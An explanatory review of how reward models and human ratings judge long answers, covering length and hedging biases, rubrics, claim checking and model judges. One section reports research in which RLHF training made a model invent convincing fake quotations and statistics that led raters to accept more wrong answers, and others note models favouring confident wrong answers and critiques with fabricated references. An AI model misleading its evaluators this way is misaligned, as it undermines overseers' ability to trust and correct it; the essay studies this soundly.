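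The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7 percent of pairs, but among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. The model predicted 61.5 percent of the raters' choices, only slightly more than always picking the longer answer would. Disagreement between raters can't explain such a low figure, because Nakano and colleagues reported 73 percent agreement, which by the formula above would let a perfect model reach about 84 percent. The 84 percent figure is approximate because they gave half credit for ties.

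When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent. The reward model had apparently learned little apart from length. Balancing worked better on the Stack Exchange data, where the reward model still predicted 61.9 percent of choices, and the model trained on it wrote shorter answers that the simulated raters preferred to the usual ones.

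### Do reward models exaggerate what raters like?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models directly with people. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs of rewrites, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

People chose the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1 percent on average. People chose the version with jargon in 20.9 percent of pairs, and the reward models in 47.5 percent. The reward models chose vague answers in about 61 percent of pairs, much more often than people did. But they chose structured answers, such as lists, about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often.

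Not all of these gaps show that training added a bias, because the people who judged the pairs hadn't supplied the training data. The researchers therefore examined 2,500 comparisons from that data. When only one answer contained jargon, the original raters had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, so the reward models may have learned from people who minded jargon less than the new judges did. Length and vagueness are better evidence of an added bias, because the reward models favoured both far more than people did, even though their relationship with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the new pairs.

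The human figures are also noisier for single pairs than for the average. Excluding ties and three-way splits leaves 89 length pairs, and the reported agreement implies that all three people chose the same answer in only about 14 of them. When a reward model disagreed with the majority on one of these pairs, the vote was often two to one. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

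The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon, padding or vagueness to answers that raters had rejected, then trained the reward models further to score the altered answers below the preferred ones. With 500 examples of each kind, the preference for length fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent and the preference for jargon from 47.5 to about 23 percent. Scores on a general test of reward models fell by less than one point.

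### Newer reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between an incorrect solution of about 184 words and a correct one that was either about as long or 477 words. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was long, while several newer models picked it less often, sometimes preferring the short incorrect solution.

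All five still penalized hedges. When both answers were wrong, they gave higher scores to "The answer is" than to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. A hedge on a correct answer is arguably a small fault, and a hedge usually makes a wrong answer less harmful. A model trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it is right, which fits the preliminary evidence on Llama 2's assertiveness. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases against length and hedges by finding the direction for each in a reward model's internal activations and removing it.

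Current training methods can still make answers much longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training with human feedback doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a set of difficult requests. The researchers then rescaled the reward to discourage needless length. The model's score on those requests rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, about the same as before training.

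This can be consistent with the results on mathematics problems, because padding a finished solution adds nothing, while a longer reply to an open request may cover more. A reward model could penalise padding and still reward coverage, in which case training would lengthen answers to open requests.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

None of these experiments tested whether training makes false answers harder for people to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did so in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages. A model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments.

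Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the model's answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They could read the passage, but had only three minutes for each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, so someone reading at an ordinary pace could have read about a fifth of one. The judges earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

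| | General, before | General, after | Task-specific, before | Task-specific, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' judgments that were wrong | 40.8% | 48.2% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Training raised approval by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 points with the task-specific one, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. The second row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. At least 71 percent of raters made more errors after training in each case, so a few gullible raters can't explain it either. The raters used the full three minutes both times.

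Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more plausibly. For example, when asked about free access to research journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and one rater agreed with it because of the "statement and statistics". The original model's arguments were easier to reject because they often contradicted themselves.

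Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the main objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code. During training, the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. When they asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, it said no for about 86 to 88 percent of questions. The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, not the story. The model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it, so the model could learn little except persuasion.

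Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full stories accounted for most of the improvement. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but the critics point out that those judges had other help.

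The objection weakens the claim that ordinary training misleads people, but raters still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and nobody has repeated that part of the study with the corrected setup. The flawed setup also resembles a real problem, because a rater who has no time to open the sources judges an argument by how convincing it sounds, much as those reward models scored it. The results are fair evidence of what training does when nobody can check the answers, but we can learn little from them about how often that happens in practice.

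### Can correct-answer rewards replace ratings?

For some tasks, developers can avoid preference judgments by having a program compare the final answer with a stored correct one. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a reward model, using the same starting model (Qwen3-4B) and training algorithm, and 5,000 questions or requests each time. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and win rates, as judged by another language model, on two sets of open-ended requests.

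| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, correct-answer reward | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, correct-answer reward | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many fields, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Correct-answer rewards improved replies to open-ended requests, but much less than the reward model did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions still fell short, reaching only 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, the reward model's lead remained after adjusting for length and layout (77.0 percent against 62.8).

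The mathematics scores suggest that preference judgments teach more than style. The model trained only on open-ended requests never saw a correct answer, yet it did almost as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from its preference data. (Theirs was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, so it also favoured a direct wrong answer over a hedged one.)

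The results for open-ended requests are harder to interpret because the judge was a language model, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, and because a win rate doesn't show whether the claims in a long answer are true. Correct-answer rewards can replace ratings for much of mathematics, where a program can check the result, but this experiment gives little reason to think they can replace ratings for explanations and reports. Longer answers could be checked with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. Someone would still have to choose and weight the criteria, so differences in priorities would remain, and a grader who can't recognise a false claim would still miss it.

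## Which changes make ratings more reliable?

A rater can miss a false claim, fail to notice an omission, or weigh faults differently from other readers. A procedure that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others. Rating accuracy separately did not help Wu and Aji's crowd workers find errors. Style control adjusts for length only after people have voted, so it can't reveal an error that nobody noticed. The separate scores that Hwang and colleagues collected gave some idea of what each expert valued, but not of whose priorities to follow. Other changes give raters more help before they choose.

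### Marking each fault

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked raters to highlight every fault in an answer, name its type and explain it. Their collection, HaluQuestQA, covers 698 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with the top-voted answer and one by GPT-4. The questions span seven fields, and each field had three raters with a relevant degree. The raters marked about 1,800 passages for five types of fault: a false assumption in the question, a false claim, irrelevant material, an omission, or an unhelpful example or reference.

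Requiring raters to mark the phrase they object to and explain why makes it harder for them to lower a rating on a general impression, and it lets others check their objections. For example, one expert marked the claim that uranium is "a fairly rare element" as false and cited the World Nuclear Association. Because the expert marked the specific phrase, readers can also see that the error doesn't affect the answer's main point that a bomb needs a rare isotope of uranium.

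Both kinds of answer scored well on factuality and relevance but poorly on completeness and references. GPT-4 made up some of its web links. The factuality scores may be too high, because unmarked sentences count as correct.

Omissions fit this method badly because they have no specific place in the text. An expert objected that an answer about mortgages left out the drawbacks of borrowing, such as fees and the risk of losing the home, and the researchers labelled all eight of its sentences incomplete. The types can also overlap. Another expert classified a sentence about diet soda as a completeness problem, although they disputed the claim itself in their written reason.

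Krippendorff's alpha for the experts' overall preferences averaged 0.36 on a sample of about 15 percent of the questions, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. With only about 15 questions per field, the order of the fields means little. These figures measure agreement on the final choice, not on which faults to highlight, so they don't show that highlighting makes raters more reliable.

In a later test, three people compared answers to 150 questions with versions that a model had rewritten to be more complete. A third of the questions came from HaluQuestQA, and the rest from ELI5 and one other dataset. Across the three datasets, agreement averaged 0.83 on which answer was more comprehensive, but only 0.31 on which they preferred. The rewriting probably made comprehensiveness easy to judge, but the gap is consistent with people agreeing about what an answer covers and still wanting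 different things from it.

### Comparing answers with a trusted reference

A rater who doesn't know the subject can compare an answer with a reference answer she has reason to trust. To test this kind of evaluation, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024; not the Fan who led *ELI5*) collected 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers in *LFQA-E*. The Chinese references came from examination papers and the English ones from top-ranked Reddit answers. Two people with relevant backgrounds reviewed each reference, and the researchers discarded it if either objected.

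In the study by Fan and colleagues, raters listed the key points in the reference, checked both answers for each one, and chose the answer that covered more of them, or called a tie. They could start only after reaching 90 percent consistency on 35 practice records. Such practice can teach people to read the instructions in the same way, but it can also screen out those who disagree for good reasons. Kappa between the two raters of each pair of answers was about 0.65. This matches the highest value among the four fields in the study by Xu and colleagues, even though Fan and colleagues had deliberately paired answers of similar quality.

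Three more people with doctorates followed the same instructions to provide a human baseline. They scored about 73 to 80 percent against the labels, depending on the language and the measure, so even well-qualified raters with a reference often disagreed with the labels.

Each comparison took about seven minutes, less than half the time that the experts hired by Xu and colleagues reported. Raters earned $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, or roughly $3 to $4 an hour, which gave them little reason to take longer. Good references are also hard to find for subjects without exams.

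The method works less well when a good answer departs from the reference. Suppose the reference for the Moon question explains the bulge but not the slight rocking. An answer that correctly adds that observers can see 59 percent of the surface gets no credit for that fact, and raters may miss the false "exactly half" in Answer A because the reference doesn't cover the point. An error in the reference would be worse. If reviewers had accepted the popular Reddit answer about blood thinners dissolving clots, careful raters would have rewarded every answer that repeated the mistake, and they would have agreed closely with one another.

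### Writing a rubric

A rubric replaces the single reference with a list of what a good answer should do and avoid, so two very different answers can both score well. HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) is a large medical example. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so harmful advice can subtract more points than a useful detail adds.

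Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use a scale from −5 to +5 for research reports and treat criteria worth 4 or 5 points in either direction as mandatory. The score is

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

A report that partly meets a criterion gets half its points. The project took more than 2,800 hours for 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 65 minutes per criterion. For each question, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made final changes. These "experts" had a strong background in science or technology and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each question's field. A specialist might have added criteria they missed.

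Criteria can take much less expert time if they come from existing texts. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark whose 9,430 criteria took just over 400 hours of expert review, or less than three minutes each, because software first extracted them from articles by experts. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ResearchQA draws some of its criteria from published surveys of a field. A rubric based on a survey has the same weakness as a reference answer, since a report gets no credit for a finding newer than the survey.

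*ReportLogic* (2026) provides the best evidence that rubrics make people agree more. Three trained experts compared the logic of 200 pairs of texts, mostly research reports, under three conditions: no rubric, a general rubric defining eight qualities, and criteria written for each pair. The last column comes from solving the kappa formula for chance agreement.

| Rubric | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
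|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.37 | 53% |
| General | 78.7% | 0.67 | 36% |
| Written for the pair | 81.7% | 0.71 | 37% |

The general rubric raised raw agreement by less than 9 points. Kappa rose so steeply partly because the raters spread their choices more evenly over "A", "B" and "tie", which lowered the agreement expected by chance. Criteria written for each pair added only another 3 points. The same three people seem to have judged the same pairs in every condition, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the pairs.

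Raters agreed least about whether a report contradicts itself (0.42 even with specific criteria). For example, one report divided Chinese households into classes whose shares add up to about 106 percent. Each figure looks plausible on its own, so a rater has to collect the figures from separate sentences and add them up to see the problem.

People agree even more when they judge one criterion at a time. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), two raters decided whether reports satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each criterion, with a kappa of 0.84 over 3,695 judgments. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.43 for overall preferences between research reports, based on 5,651 pairs, each judged by three experts. The comparison is rough because the reports and raters differ, and the 3,695 judgments cover only 12 reports.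 A rubric also doesn't guarantee agreement. Physicians sometimes disagree when applying HealthBench's criteria, and Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model left 81.8 percent of the variation in the physicians' judgments unexplained.

Reviewers may also agree about which criteria belong in a rubric. In *CompareDR* (2026), three people were unanimous on 93 percent of decisions to keep, revise or remove a proposed criterion, although unanimity is easy if most proposals are plainly acceptable. Reviewers who agree on the criteria may still disagree about how many points each one deserves. In *LifeSearch* (2026), raters give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1, and the guidelines restrict subjective preferences to optional aspects of a task. That restriction should reduce disagreement, but only by giving raters' tastes less influence on the score.

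### One answer, several verdicts

Checking answers claim by claim can reverse the ranking given by overall ratings. Suppose a rater compares two answers about the Moon. She gives Answer A 4 out of 5 because it explains how the Moon's spin slowed, and gives the plainer Answer B 3 out of 5. When she checks the claims, she finds that five of A's six are true and all four of B's are. B now ranks higher, with 100 percent of its claims true compared with 83 percent of A's.

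The second verdict ignores what B leaves out. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by setting a number of facts, K, that a reader wants. Precision P is the share of claims that are true. Recall R is the number of true claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1. The score is

2PR / (P + R)

For a reader who wants six facts (K = 6), A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.80. For one who wants four, A scores 0.91 and B scores 1. However, B's remark about other moons counts as much as A's explanation of the bulge, so B could reach a perfect score at K = 6 by adding two true but irrelevant facts.

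A rubric can give the explanation more weight. Applying the formula from Sharma and colleagues to some invented criteria gives:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the match between spin and orbit | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how gravity slowed the spin | +4 | Yes | No |
| Mentions that other moons behave the same way | +1 | No | Yes |
| Gives a false figure for the visible surface | −2 | Yes | No |

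A scores (5 + 4 − 2) / 10 = 0.70 and B scores (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.60. If the deduction for the false figure is 4 points instead of 2, A drops to 0.50 and B wins. At 3 points they tie. Two raters could agree about every claim and criterion and still choose different winners, because checking can't determine whether to deduct 2 points or 4 for the error.

### What claim checking costs

Min and colleagues found that checking claims by hand is slow and expensive, even for short biographies. Wei, Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker that searches Google for each fact. It agreed with crowd workers on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged the checker correct in 76, so human labels are not always the better standard.

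A method that checks individual facts well does not necessarily compare answers well. Fan and colleagues tested FineSurE, which uses a language model to check texts fact by fact. Running on GPT-4o, it matched the human verdict on 45.4 percent of pairs. GPT-4o matched 57.5 percent when asked directly, and a rule based only on length matched 47.7 percent. FineSurE may have counted facts accurately but given too much weight to minor ones, or the researchers may have used a poor method to turn its scores into a choice.

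### Critiques written by a model

A model can also read the answer first and point out possible faults, so that the rater checks specific objections instead of searching the whole text. Similarly, the freelancers did well when they knew which clause to examine. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. Raters who saw the critiques found more flaws, including some in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

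In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers judge whether claims were true, with help from either a model's explanation or passages from a search. People were faster with the explanations and about as accurate as with the passages, but they tended to follow an explanation even when it was wrong. Giving an argument for each side reduced this reliance, but people were still not significantly more accurate than with the passages. Showing an explanation together with the passages was no better than showing the passages alone.

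A critique can therefore raise average accuracy and still do harm. Suppose that a rater is right 60 percent of the time alone, 90 percent with a correct critique and 35 percent with a wrong one (the figures are invented). If the model is right 80 percent of the time, her accuracy rises to

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.79

When the model's critique is wrong, as it is in a fifth of cases, rater accuracy falls from 60 percent to 35 percent. Other raters who read the same critique will tend to make the same mistake, so adding more raters won't help.

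More recent studies show how readily experts revise their judgments. Huang and colleagues found that specialists did much better when they could review evidence from automatic checkers, an improvement they confirmed using their hidden claims. The experts hired by Hwang and colleagues rarely insisted on their own verdict after a model disagreed with it. That study had no similar standard for checking the revisions, so some of the experts may have given up a correct verdict.

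*ReportLogic* gave raters similar help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote criteria for each pair and included pointers to passages worth inspecting. Raters could reject badly formed criteria, but they all saw the same pointers, so their agreement may have been higher partly because they looked in the same places. The experiment did not measure whether they caught more errors.

Critiques can contain errors of their own. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on their experts' marks to find incomplete sentences. It picked the same sentence as the experts 37 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for models without this training. It also produced fake web references in about 20 percent of test cases. Sampling 20 critiques and keeping the most consistent one reduced this to about 10 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but a rater still has to open any source that a critique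 cites.

### Which problem does each change address?

| Change | Missed errors | Missed omissions | Differing priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking faults | Makes objections easy to check, but unmarked errors still pass | Weak, because an omission has no location | Shows what each rater minds |
| Trusted reference | Helps on points that the reference covers | Strong for the same points | Replaces the raters' priorities with those behind the reference |
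| Rubric | Catches errors that its writers anticipated | Strong if the writers know the field | Sets the weights in advance |
| Claim checking | Strong with good sources and enough time | None, unless the score includes a target | None, because every claim counts equally |
| Model critique | Helps when right, misleads when wrong | Can suggest omissions, with the same risk | None |

Rubrics and claim checking complement each other, because a rubric can list what an answer should cover but can't anticipate every false claim a model might make. The last column differs from the other two because people with different priorities may not be making an error that needs correcting. A developer can publish the weights it gives to accuracy and completeness, or report the two separately so readers can apply their own weights.

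### What do model judges solve?

Model judges make detailed rating affordable. In *DRBench Pro*, grading 2,304 reports cost $629, or about 27 cents each. Experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues cost about $8 per report for only an overall ranking. Using a model also avoids rater fatigue when there are a hundred or more criteria.

Different models still judge the same answers differently. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same expert criteria to research reports and agreed on 78.5 percent of judgments (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9 percent of judgments about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent of those about depth or listing required items. A rubric therefore leaves the most room for interpretation where criteria are hardest to turn into a checklist.

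Sharma and colleagues compared model judges with nine human raters using macro F1, which averages accuracy over the possible verdicts and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 when they could only mark each criterion as met or not met, but 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. Adding short examples to the criteria raised the scores by 0.01 to 0.04. Having a model expand the wording of the criteria lowered them by about 0.15 to 0.22, perhaps because the extra text changed what the criteria meant.

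Models do worse when they have to choose between two similar answers. On the pairs in *LFQA-E*, GPT-5 averaged 62.5 percent accuracy, even when given the reference. Models also rarely recognise a tie. GPT-4o did best of the seven models tested on this, but it identified only 9.2 percent of the English ties and 14.6 percent of the Chinese ones.

Surface features influence model judges too. *ReportLogic* altered reports without changing their logic and found that extra length swayed the judges most consistently. OpenAI's o3 also often preferred reports with planted gaps in their reasoning, possibly because it filled in the missing steps itself. Rubrics don't entirely remove this problem. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Google and OpenAI tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28), either because they met more criteria or because the judge favoured length.

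A single judge also applies one set of priorities to every answer, which removes disagreement from the results without resolving it. Researchers usually test these judges against human ratings, so a judge that misses the same errors as the raters will look accurate.
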